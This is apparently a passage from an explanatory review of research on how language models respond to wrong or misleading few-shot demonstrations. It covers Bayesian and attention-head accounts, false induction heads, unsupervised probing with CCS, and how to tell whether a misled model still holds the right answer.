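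*AutoElicit* (2024) cites a study that tested whether language models satisfy the martingale property, another consequence of Bayesian prediction. For example, a model given a series of coin flips might predict a 60% chance of heads. A researcher draws the next flip from that prediction, adds it to the prompt and asks again. Averaged over the two possible flips, the new prediction should still be 60%, because a flip generated from the model's own prediction contains no new information. The study found that language models violate this property and concluded that their in-context learning is not Bayesian.

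### Fitting belief curves to real models

Models may still come close to Bayesian updating without following it exactly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* fits a modified version of the theory to real models. In the two-labeller example, every wrong label adds the same amount to the log odds of "reversed". The modified version lets the returns diminish:

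> log odds = b + γ × N^(1−α)

Here N is the number of demonstrations, b is the log of the prior odds, γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the returns from adding demonstrations diminish. When α is zero, the formula describes an ideal Bayesian reasoner. In the two-labeller example, b = −2.94 and γ = 2.94.

A small change in α can greatly delay the switch to the new rule. If the prior odds against the rule are 19 to 1 and γ is 0.5, the rule becomes more probable than not after 6 demonstrations when α is 0, and after 35 when α is 0.5. The discount comes from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), which applies it to training, where a real network gains less from each update than an ideal Bayesian learner would.

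In one test, *Belief Dynamics* used financial news with permuted sentiment labels. The fitted formula predicted how much probability the model would give these labels, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results on held-out data.

The high correlation supports a gradual build-up of evidence, but not Bayesian updating in particular. Many other S-shaped curves would correlate strongly with the same data. The correlation covers runs in which the researchers also altered the model's activations to push it towards or away from the permuted labels, so it doesn't measure the effect of demonstrations alone. The researchers also fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, which can hide large differences in how the model responds to individual ones.

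*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) examines a simpler case, in which models predict the flips of a biased coin. The predictions moved towards the right distribution as the prompts included more flips. As few as three examples made a significant difference, but even 100 did not make the predictions match it fully. Larger models were no better overall, and the one with 12 billion parameters was mostly worse than smaller models in the same family.

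A single wrong demonstration would also do more harm if the model gave each demonstration less weight than Bayes' rule requires. If each label in the two-labeller example counted for only a tenth as much, and the priors were equal, the predicted chance of a correct answer would be 0.87 after eight right labels and 0.82 after seven right and one wrong. This five-point loss is in the same direction as the losses Jiao and colleagues reported, but smaller than most of them. The order of the demonstrations would still make no difference if they all counted equally.

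### Copying by attention heads

The other explanation involves induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If a passage contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", an induction head makes "Curie" more probable.

Two heads in different layers do this together. When the model processes the first "Curie", a previous-token head records there that the token before it was "Marie". When the model reaches the second "Marie", the induction head uses that record to find "Curie" and copies it into the prediction.

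Film reviews in a prompt are rarely identical, so classification requires a looser match. Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, traced the process in Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They describe three steps:

1. The model collects the meaning of each review at the token just before its label, such as the colon in "Sentiment:".
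2. Attention heads copy this information to the label token, which then carries both the label and the meaning of the review.
3. At the final colon, other heads look for label tokens that carry a similar meaning and copy their labels into the prediction.

None of these steps requires a correct label. When Cho and colleagues replaced correct labels with wrong ones, almost the same number of heads copied the review's meaning to the label token. But the review's true sentiment became easier to read from the label token when the label matched it, and harder when the label contradicted it. Cho and colleagues suggest that a few wrong labels often do little harm because this effect partly filters them out. They suspect, but did not directly test, that the filtering is weaker in larger models. That would fit Wei and colleagues' finding that larger models follow permuted labels more.

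Their account also explains some effects that the two-labeller example cannot. The model encodes nearby texts in the prompt more similarly, so the last demonstrations tend to match the question best and have more influence. More than half of the heads that copied labels did not favour the correct label for the question. These heads push the prediction towards whichever label is most common in the prompt, a bias that Zhao and colleagues observed in GPT-3.

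Cho and colleagues tested the third step in Llama 3 8B by blocking attention from the final colon to the demonstration labels. Accuracy with four demonstrations fell from 68.6% to 58.3%, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen connections changed it by less than 0.1 points. The zero-shot score was 50.7%, so this step accounts for a little more than half of the demonstrations' benefit. The rest must reach the answer in other ways. For example, the final colon may copy from earlier colons, where the model has already made its own predictions.

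### Where correct and wrong prompts diverge

Cho and colleagues mainly studied correct demonstrations. Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to look for where in a model wrong demonstrations begin to affect the answer.

A transformer keeps a running total of activations for each token, and every layer adds to it. After the last layer, the model rescales the total and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives a score called a logit for every possible next token, and a further calculation turns the logits into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same operation to the total after an earlier layer:

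> logits after layer ℓ = W × LayerNorm(h after layer ℓ)

In this formula, h is the running total at the last token of the prompt, LayerNorm is the rescaling step, and W is the matrix. For the final layer, the formula gives the model's actual prediction.

Halawi and colleagues applied the formula at every layer of 11 models. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the demonstrations had correct or permuted labels. The two accuracies then diverged sharply, at roughly the same depth for nearly every dataset. They call the layers where this happens the critical layers, and locate them where the gap first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this was between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets. In Llama 2 7B, it was between layers 13 and 17.

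After the critical layers, accuracy kept rising with correct labels but fell with permuted ones. Halawi and colleagues call this fall overthinking, because the model would have done better by stopping earlier. In Llama 2 7B, the prediction after layer 19 was more accurate than the final one on all 14 of their main datasets. The effect also appeared in instruction-tuned models. It did not appear with every prompt, however. Across 15 wordings of the film-review prompt, accuracy with wrong labels rose and then fell for ten, but not for four.

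To find out which components were responsible, they removed parts of the late layers. Each layer has attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The table gives average calibrated accuracy.

| Model and labels | Full model | Without late layers | Without late heads | Without late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, permuted | 37.42% | 47.72% | 47.58% | 37.97% |
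| GPT-J, correct | 65.54% | 64.00% | 64.46% | 65.84% |
| GPT-2 XL, permuted | 41.97% | 44.63% | 46.09% | 42.88% |
| GPT-2 XL, correct | 54.19% | 53.68% | 54.09% | 52.47% |
| GPT-NeoX, permuted | 45.19% | 46.06% | 44.44% | 44.78% |
| GPT-NeoX, correct | 61.68% | 62.15% | 60.86% | 56.78% |

Removing GPT-J's layers after layer 16 raised its accuracy with permuted labels by 10.3 points and lowered its accuracy with correct labels by only 1.5. Removing just the late attention heads had almost the same effect, while removing just the late MLPs had very little. This is strong evidence that the late heads cause much of GPT-J's accuracy loss from permuted labels. They don't cause all of it, since GPT-J without its late layers was still 16 points less accurate with permuted labels than with correct ones, compared with 28 points for the full model.

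The GPT-NeoX results are a reason not to generalise from GPT-J. Removing GPT-NeoX's late layers raised accuracy by only 0.87 points with permuted labels, less than the standard error of either accuracy figure, and by 0.47 points with correct labels. Removing only its late heads lowered accuracy slightly. The table therefore does not clearly show that GPT-NeoX's late layers are specifically harmful when labels are wrong, even though permuted labels lowered the full model's accuracy by 16 points.

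### False induction heads

Halawi and colleagues then looked for the individual heads that copy wrong labels. They define a false induction head by three properties:

- It attends mainly to the labels of the demonstrations.
- It attends especially to labels that follow inputs of the same class as the question.
- It raises the probability of the labels it attends to.

They searched with a toy task in which the model sorts words into vegetables, sports and animals. If the prompt labels "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport" and then asks about "beet", a false induction head attends to the three "sport" labels and makes "sport" more probable. To measure the first two properties, they gave every head a score:

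> score = attention to labels after same-class inputs − (attention to labels after other inputs) ÷ (number of labels − 1)

Suppose there are three possible labels, and a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the labels after vegetables and a total of 0.2 to the other labels. Its score is 0.6 − 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.5. A head that gives 0.2 to each class's labels scores zero. In the three models in the table, scores were low in the early layers and rose around the critical layers.

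Halawi and colleagues set the output of GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, to zero. This closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels, averaged over the 14 datasets, and lowered accuracy with correct labels by about 1.3 points. Removing five randomly chosen heads barely narrowed the gap and sometimes widened it. The researchers had chosen the five highest-scoring heads using only the toy task, so the effect on real datasets shows that these heads play a similar role across tasks.

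The heads explain less of the harm from inconsistent labels. Removing them closed about 31% of the gap for random labels and 15% for half-correct ones. That makes sense if the heads copy from demonstrations of the same class, because inconsistent demonstrations give them conflicting labels to copy.

The researchers checked the third property by applying the logit lens to each head's output separately. On the toy task, the five heads raised the wrong label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04. The logit lens rescales each output before converting it to logits, so the 6.5 figure shows which label the heads promote but overstates their effect on the answer if their outputs are small.

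Halawi and colleagues also tested the film-review task with "A" and "B" in place of "Positive" and "Negative". With permuted labels, accuracy fell in the later layers in both versions, but stopping at an earlier layer gave better-than-chance accuracy only with the ordinary words. They conclude that the ordinary meanings of the labels matter, and that the model doesn't treat permuted labels as just another arbitrary set of names.

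The late fall in the "A" and "B" version also shows that copying labels isn't a fault in itself. Nothing makes "A" the true label for a good film, so a model that moves from chance towards the opposite assignment has learned the assignment in its prompt. The same heads may therefore help a model learn useful new labels and mislead it when the labels are wrong.

Halawi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only text classification with many wrong demonstrations, that removing the heads leaves most of the gap, and that they may have missed other components that contribute to the errors. They also note that setting a head's output to zero can disrupt a model for unrelated reasons, because the later layers never received such values in training, and suggest using the head's average output instead. Jiao and colleagues' attention heads and Li and colleagues' neurons likewise accounted for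 only part of the errors in their models.

### Inferring an answer and then choosing a label

One possible explanation for the difference between ordinary and arbitrary labels is that models first work out an answer and then choose a word for it. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) tested this idea in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, using tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some prompts used the labels "true" and "false", and others used unrelated labels such as "cat" and "dog".

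One experiment used two prompts with different questions. In the first, the demonstrations used the labels "true" and "false", and the model answered "true". In the second, "cat" stood for true and "dog" for false, and the model answered "dog". The activations at the last token of the first prompt were then copied to the same position and layer in the second. If these activations held only the word "true", the model might output "true". If they held nothing about the answer yet, the model should still output "dog". But if they held the answer in a form that did not depend on the label words, the later layers should turn it into "cat".

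Tao and colleagues call the share of cases with this last result the flip rate, and count 70% as adequate support for their hypothesis and 90% as very strong. In Gemma 7B, the flip rate peaked around layers 18 to 20 of 28. They report that the hypothesis held across several datasets and in all four of their base models, the largest being Llama 3.1 70B. They generally included only cases in which the model's accuracy was above 70%, so the results don't show how models fail to use new labels.

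The same two stages could produce errors when the labels are permuted. The model would first work out that a review is positive, and its later layers would then follow the demonstrations and output "Negative". This could also explain the result of Halawi and colleagues' test with "A" and "B" as labels. Before the later layers match the answer to the labels in the prompt, the answer may resemble an ordinary word such as "Positive" closely enough for the logit lens to detect it, but it would have no connection with "A".

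Cho and colleagues also found that the information needed for an answer is available well before the model's last layer. They trained a simple classifier on the activations after layer 34 of Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers. The classifier reached 84.3% accuracy, compared with 66.2% for the full model's own answers, but it had learned from 256 labelled examples for each task, while the model saw only four demonstrations.

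### Do the explanations compete?

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves from the steps it uses and the parts that carry them out. *Belief Dynamics* applies this distinction to language models. On this view, the Bayesian account and the attention-head account can both be right, because the first describes the problem, which is to predict text from an unknown source, and the second describes some of the parts. If a prompt includes more positive reviews labelled "Negative", a head that copies labels from similar inputs will copy more "Negative" labels onto new positive reviews. The effect on the answer would resemble growing confidence that the labeller reverses the labels.

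The accounts compete where they predict different results. Copying by attention heads gives a reason for the order of the demonstrations to matter, while the Bayesian account does not. But knowing which heads copy labels isn't enough to predict how many wrong demonstrations it will take to change a model's answer, a number that researchers can estimate from the fitted curves.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to separate the two accounts with an artificial task. They arranged 16 unrelated nouns in a ring or a four-by-four grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B the sequence of nouns visited on a random walk through it. The model had to continue with a neighbour of the last noun, which it could do by inferring the whole layout or by copying a noun that had followed that one earlier in the sequence.

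They found that the model needed more text to learn the grid than to learn the ring. They take this as a sign of inference, because the grid is more complex, with 24 connections to the ring's 16. But a walk of a given length also uses each connection less often on the grid, so a model that only copied could be slower there too.

The activations provide better evidence. When a prompt mixed equal amounts of both walks, the activations contained the ring and the grid in separate directions. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying alone would have produced a single blend. Adding the difference between the two layouts to the activations also moved the model's predictions about 45% of the way from its usual ring predictions to its usual grid predictions. The effect was much weaker for connections missing from the prompt, which suggests that the model also relied on pairs of nouns it had seen.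 Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that inference and copying operate side by side, and that "believe" or "copy" may be a false choice.

Researchers could test more directly whether false induction heads are part of how a model accumulates evidence. They could give the model demonstrations with permuted labels and fit the curve from *Belief Dynamics* before and after removing these heads. If the heads are involved, removing them should lower γ, the strength of the evidence from the demonstrations, and leave b, the prior, about the same.

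## Whether a misled model still knows the answer

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when a researcher asks for the capital of Australia. The researcher then puts two false demonstrations in front of the same question:

> Question: What is the capital of Turkey? Answer: Istanbul
>
> Question: What is the capital of Brazil? Answer: São Paulo
>
> Question: What is the capital of Australia? Answer:

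Both demonstrations give a country's largest city instead of its capital, and the model now answers "Sydney". It may seem obvious that the model still knows the capital. The argument for this is:

1. The model answers correctly without the demonstrations.
2. The demonstrations do not change its weights.
3. A researcher can still read the right answer from its activations.
4. Therefore the model knows the right answer and outputs something else.

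The argument can fail in several places. The original answer may have been a guess. The model may not work out the right answer when it processes the misleading prompt. A probe may detect information that the model never uses. "Sydney" may not be a mistake if the demonstrations have changed the task.

### Lucky guesses

A model gets some multiple-choice questions right by luck. If it scores 70% on 1,000 four-option questions and guesses evenly whenever it does not know the answer, the usual correction for guessing gives (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.6. The model would then know 600 answers and guess about 100 of the other 400 correctly, so about one in seven of its right answers would be luck. If false demonstrations turn a lucky answer into a wrong one, the model has not lost or hidden anything it knew. Real models rarely guess evenly, and partial knowledge often lets them rule out an option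 or two, so the correction gives only a rough estimate of how many right answers are lucky.

Researchers can remove most lucky answers by repeating each question with the options in a different order. A model that guesses anew each time would pick the right option in all three orders only 1.6% of the time. When Wang and colleagues used this check in *MISLEADQA*, fewer answers followed the false passage, so lucky guesses had probably made the models look easier to mislead than they were.

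### What fixed weights show

By definition, in-context learning does not change the model's weights. If the researcher removes the demonstrations, the model will give "Canberra" the same probability as it did before they were added, so it has not lost its ability to answer the question without them.

But the same weights also produce "Sydney" after the misleading demonstrations. The model might work out "Canberra" and then output another city, or it might never work out the right answer with that prompt. Calling "Canberra" competence and "Sydney" performance, as a linguist might, does not show which of these happens. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) raise this problem for their own method of reading answers from activations in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The method works only if the model can judge whether a text is true and does so while processing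 it, and they write that it is unclear when both conditions hold.

How a model represents truth may also depend on the prompt. Many researchers look for a "truth direction" in a model's activation space that separates true statements from false ones. They can find it by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares this direction with and without added context, and reports that its angle and relative size change, and that these changes depend consistently on the layer.

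A probe trained on bare statements could therefore fail on a misleading prompt even if the model still held the information in a slightly different form. The same paper cites earlier work in which probes trained on factual statements also worked for questions about a passage in the prompt, so a probe can sometimes still work when the context changes. Researchers can test whether the change of context is the problem by training one probe on bare questions and another on questions with demonstrations, then comparing their accuracy on misleading prompts.

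### Reading answers without labels

Researchers usually train probes on statements that people have labelled as true or false. Burns and colleagues developed a method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), that uses neither human labels nor the model's outputs, since both can be wrong. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be right answers to a clear question.

1. The researcher writes out each question with both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
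2. The model processes both texts, and the researcher records the activations at the last token of each.
3. The researcher subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise a probe could simply detect which word came last.
4. A program trains a probe that turns the activations for each text into a probability that the text is true, choosing the probe with the lowest loss:

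> loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first part of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second part penalises this. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

The method sorts the answers into two groups without identifying which group is true. Burns and colleagues tried both possibilities and reported the higher accuracy, so even a useless probe would score at least 50%.

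They tested six models on ten datasets, each converted into questions with two possible answers. They compared CCS with zero-shot scores calibrated so that the model chose each answer half the time. To mislead the models, they then put a list of seven questions with absurd answers before each test question. According to the list, people in the United States live for 10 years and the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Some questions had no right answer, such as one about the square root of a banana. The table gives average accuracy.

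| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot, misleading list | CCS | CCS, misleading list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 65.6% | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 75.5% | 78.5% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 59.2% | 61.7% | 61.2% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 56.0% | 71.5% | 73.2% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 70.9% | 82.1% | 83.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 88.2% | 77.6% | 75.0% |
| Average without T0 | 67.2% | 65.4% | 71.2% | 71.2% |

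The list lowered zero-shot accuracy by an average of 1.8 points across five models and left their average CCS accuracy unchanged. These averages exclude T0 because its training included nine of the ten datasets. Only UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, lost much accuracy, and two of the other models did better with the list. So almost all the evidence that a model can keep the answer internally while its output gets worse comes from UnifiedQA.

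The false answers may not have caused UnifiedQA's loss of accuracy. Burns and colleagues report that a list with correct answers had a similar effect, and suggest that an unusual prompt may be enough to lower accuracy. They also found that when UnifiedQA judged film reviews without the list, its most probable tokens were "positive" and "negative". Adding the list made both words less probable relative to irrelevant tokens, many of them numbers like those in the list. Burns and colleagues take this as some evidence that the model was imitating the false text. But it could equally have been imitating the form of the answers, which would also have happened with a list of true ones.

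UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input text, and a decoder, which produces the answer. The CCS figures in the table come from the encoder, where the misleading list did not lower accuracy. When Burns and colleagues applied CCS to the decoder, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. The answer was still readable in the encoder after it had become harder to read in the decoder. This fits with Halawi and colleagues' later finding that other models have "critical layers" after which permuted labels begin to lower accuracy.

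### What a probe may detect instead of truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can satisfy the CCS loss without tracking truth. It can instead track any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of words. It could give "Yes" probability 1 and "No" probability 0 for every question with an even number of words, and the reverse for all others. The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and neither would be near 0.5, so the loss would be zero. A low loss is therefore no evidence that a probe has found the truth.

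The proof does not show that CCS would find such a property in practice. That depends on which differences stand out most in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments with added distractions. In one, they gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The CCS probes' accuracy at detecting whether a review was positive fell to 50%, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. In another experiment, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a reviewer called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, largely regardless of what the review said.

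One of their experiments used demonstrations much like the misleading ones in few-shot tests. In the prompt, a character named Alice sorted texts by topic and was right except when the topic was a company, which the prompt explained by her dislike of capitalism. The researchers then added a new text without Alice's answer. When it was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would have given. The rest predicted the right topic, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

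Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce this last result with three other models, on which CCS remained accurate. They did confirm the problem with random words, which reduced CCS to 53% accuracy on Mistral 7B. To correct for this, they sorted the prompts into groups with similar activations and subtracted each group's average, which removed much of the difference between one random word and another. This raised accuracy to 77%, compared with 94% for a probe trained on correct labels.

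Better methods may filter out random words, but a simulated opinion is harder to separate from knowledge. To predict text well, a model has to represent what different writers would say, including writers who are wrong. After false demonstrations, its activations might contain both the true answer and the answer a mistaken writer would give. Both sets of answers can be consistent, so a consistency test cannot distinguish them. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not solve this problem. Farquhar and colleagues also caution that, in their experiment with Alice's stated opinion, the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" matched an earlier one in the prompt, rather than anyone's opinion.

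A probe trained on correct labels avoids some of these difficulties, because the labels specify what it should detect. Such probes worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, including those in which CCS failed. In Burns and colleagues' tests, the probes averaged 83.7% accuracy without the misleading list and 84.3% with it, so the activations still contained information about the right answer. But these probes learn from labels that the model did not have when it answered, so their success does not show that the model was using that information.

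### Testing whether the model uses the information

Researchers can test this by changing activations along a truth direction and measuring the effect on the output. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) did so in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, a study of why models develop truth directions.

Their explanation is that false statements tend to appear together. If a document claims that the moon landing was a hoax, its next claim is also more likely to be false. A model that tracks whether the text so far is true can therefore predict the rest better. Their evidence that false claims appear together is weak. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. However, the labels record whether an event happened, and an article can truthfully report that an event did not happen.

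A small artificial model provides clearer support. Ravfogel and colleagues trained it on short sequences containing two facts, either both correct or both random. It memorised the correct facts within about 1,000 training batches, but its activations began to separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500. At about the same time, a false first fact began to lower the probability the model gave to the correct second fact, even though it had already memorised that fact.

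They found a similar effect in Llama 3 8B, using sentences about which language a person speaks. The right language was about 4.6 times more probable after two true sentences than after two false ones. They then took the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences, multiplied it by three, and added it to the activations in layer 11. This tended to make the right language more probable, even after false sentences.

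The added vector was the same for every question, so it could not contain any particular person's language. The model must have supplied that information itself, which is better evidence than a probe's success that the model still had the information and could use it. Alternatively, some languages may have appeared more often in the true sentences than in the false ones, and the vector might have pushed the model towards those languages whoever the question was about. A test with languages balanced between true and false sentences would rule this out.

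### Answers that a model ranks first but does not give

Gekhman and colleagues showed that a model's activations can contain information that is missing from its output, even when nothing in the prompt is misleading. They define a model as having hidden knowledge if scores from its activations rank correct answers above incorrect ones more reliably than any score based on its output probabilities.

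One study compared a probe with three scores based on output probabilities: the probability of the answer, the same probability corrected for length, and the probability of "True" when the model was asked whether the answer was correct. The researchers used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. The probe did best for all three models and all four kinds of question.

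The probe measured 57% more knowledge than the best output score in Gemma 2 9B, but only 14% more in Llama 3 8B. Asking the model whether an answer was correct worked better than the other two output scores for every model, and it greatly narrowed the gap with the probe for Llama. Researchers can therefore bring out much of this knowledge in some models by asking them to check an answer instead of producing one.

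For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. But for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. Luck would explain some of these cases if there were only a few wrong answers to beat, but a random ranking would put the correct answer first among 100 candidates only 1% of the time.

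The practical benefit was small. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time on average, and using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer whenever it was missing from the samples, the probe reached 32.0%. Much of the information was therefore unavailable to anyone relying on the answers the models produced.

Ranking answers is a more demanding test than judging one statement at a time. A probe might detect that a model is unsure about "Sydney" even if the activations contain no trace of "Canberra". To show that the misled model still has the right answer, a probe should rank "Canberra" above "Sydney", "Melbourne" and other plausible cities while the false demonstrations are in the prompt. Gekhman and colleagues did not use false demonstrations, and their models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their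 results support the claim that models can know more than their outputs reveal, but they do not show how often this explains a misled model's errors.

### When the wrong answer fits the task

Demonstrations can also change what counts as a good answer. If a prompt labels every positive review "Negative" and every negative review "Positive", a reasonable reader might conclude that the task is to give the opposite label. A model that usually does so, as text-davinci-002 did in Wei and colleagues' tests, must be able to tell positive reviews from negative ones. It is doing the new task correctly, just as it would be if it followed demonstrations that used the labels "A" and "B".

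Following a false rule shows that a model knows the true answer only if it needs that answer to apply the rule, as it does when it has to reverse a label. A model that answers "Sydney" may be following the pattern of largest cities, which it can do without knowing the capital of Australia. A model can also use the false law of force in Li and colleagues' benchmark to calculate 24 newtons without knowing any physics.

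An added instruction can reduce the ambiguity, as in Jeripity Venkata's tests. If the model answers "Canberra" once the prompt warns that some examples contain mistakes, its earlier answer, "Sydney", probably reflected how it interpreted the task. If it still answers "Sydney", a probe could help determine whether "Canberra" can still be read from its activations.

Whether this information counts as knowledge depends on the definition. If knowing a fact means giving it when asked, the model knows the capital with the bare question but not with the misleading prompt. If it means that a researcher can read the fact from the activations, the model may know the capital in both cases. These results are compatible, so a study of misled models should state which definition it uses.

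### A thousand questions answered three ways

Test results are easier to interpret when researchers compare answers to individual questions. In this invented example, a model answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question has one right option, one that a false rule predicts, and two others. The model answers every question without demonstrations, then with correct ones, and then with ones that follow the false rule.

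| Demonstrations | Right answers | Right before, now wrong | Wrong before, now right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | | |
| Correct | 780 | 40 | 120 |
| False | 420 | 310 | 30 |

The last two columns compare each prompt with the zero-shot answers. With correct demonstrations, the model gained 120 correct answers and lost 40, for a net gain of 80. The demonstrations may therefore have misled the model on up to 40 questions that it could otherwise answer, which can't be seen from the totals alone.

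Some of these changes are probably luck. Corrected for guessing, a zero-shot score of 700 suggests that the model knew about 600 answers and guessed on the other 400. If it guessed again on those 400 with the second prompt, it would gain about 75 right answers and lose about 75. The 120 gains therefore do not show that the demonstrations helped the model recall 120 more facts.

It is tempting to count a fact as known if the model gave the right answer with either the zero-shot prompt or the correct demonstrations. That gives 700 + 120 = 820. But each extra attempt gives a guessing model another chance. Two independent guesses among four options succeed at least once 44% of the time:

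> 1 − 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.4375

A model that knew none of the answers would therefore appear to know about 440 of them. One that knew 600 and guessed on the other 400 would appear to know 600 + 175 = 775, even if the demonstrations had no effect. With a third prompt, the chance of guessing correctly at least once rises to 58%. If a researcher keeps trying new prompts and counts every success, the model will eventually appear to know almost every answer.

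A stricter count includes only the 660 questions the model got right with both prompts. Two independent guesses are both right only 6% of the time, so few of these are likely to be luck. This count may be too low, because some of the 120 gains may be facts the model could produce only after seeing the format. Reporting both the 660 and the 820 is more informative than reporting either alone, provided the researcher explains how much guessing could inflate the 820.

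The false demonstrations lowered the total number of right answers by 280, but they turned 310 right answers into wrong ones. Of these, 260 match the false rule. If the model had chosen at random among the three wrong options, only about 103 would have matched. Suppose that on each lost question it either followed the rule or chose at random among the wrong options. Then it followed the rule on about 235 questions and chose at random on about 75, matching the rule by chance on 25 of them. The demonstrations mostly taught the model the false rule rather than just confusing it.

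Those 235 questions are the best candidates for cases where the model knows the answer but gives a different one, though it may have originally guessed some of them correctly by luck. Of the 300 questions that the model got wrong without demonstrations, it got only 30 right with false demonstrations, whereas fresh guesses would have produced about 75 right answers. This suggests that the false rule also influenced the model's answers to questions it did not know. To screen out lucky guesses, the researcher could ask each of the 235 questions again without demonstrations, with the options in several orders, and then use a probe only on those that the model answers correctly every time.

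### Separating false content from added text

Even meaningless added text can change a model's answers. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of invented words before questions from four benchmarks. They used ten such texts and up to 500 questions from each benchmark. They asked each question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it to estimate how often the model was right in each condition.

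They measured how far this rate changed for each question and report the average size of the change, ignoring its direction, as instability. They also report the average loss on the 10% of questions where the added text did the most harm. The table gives the results on MMLU-Pro for four models that did not reason before answering, with all changes in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Loss on the worst 10% |
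|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The meaningless text left GPT-4.1's overall accuracy unchanged because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. On the worst-affected tenth of the questions, its chance of a right answer fell by about 20 points. Across all the models and benchmarks, instability reached 13.6 points and the loss on the worst-affected questions reached 53.2.

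These figures would be too high without a correction for chance. If a model is right half the time on a question, two sets of 20 attempts will differ by about 13 points on average even when nothing has changed. Zhang and colleagues estimated this chance difference by drawing groups of answers from the attempts without added text and comparing them as if some had come from the other condition, then subtracted it from their measurements. A study that asks each question only once per prompt, as in the invented example, cannot make this correction.

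The affected questions differed between models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between models' changes was zero, so a list of fragile questions from one model would not help in testing another. A model's uncertainty without the added text was somewhat related to the size of the change, but did not predict whether its accuracy would rise or fall. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reason step by step, instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 points to 1.3, and the loss on the worst questions fell from 19.7 to 6.4.

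They also replaced the invented words with 20 earlier questions from the same benchmark and the model's answers. Of the kinds of text they tested with GPT-5.4, this caused the most instability. Such a history closely resembles a few-shot prompt, so demonstrations will probably change some answers regardless of their content.

A fair test of false demonstrations therefore needs controls. In the thousand-question example, some of the 310 lost answers might also have changed after correct demonstrations or irrelevant text of the same length. Burns and colleagues' list of questions is a real case in which correct answers had much the same effect as false ones. To measure how much harm the false content does, researchers can change only the answers in the demonstrations and compare the model's results question by question over repeated attempts.
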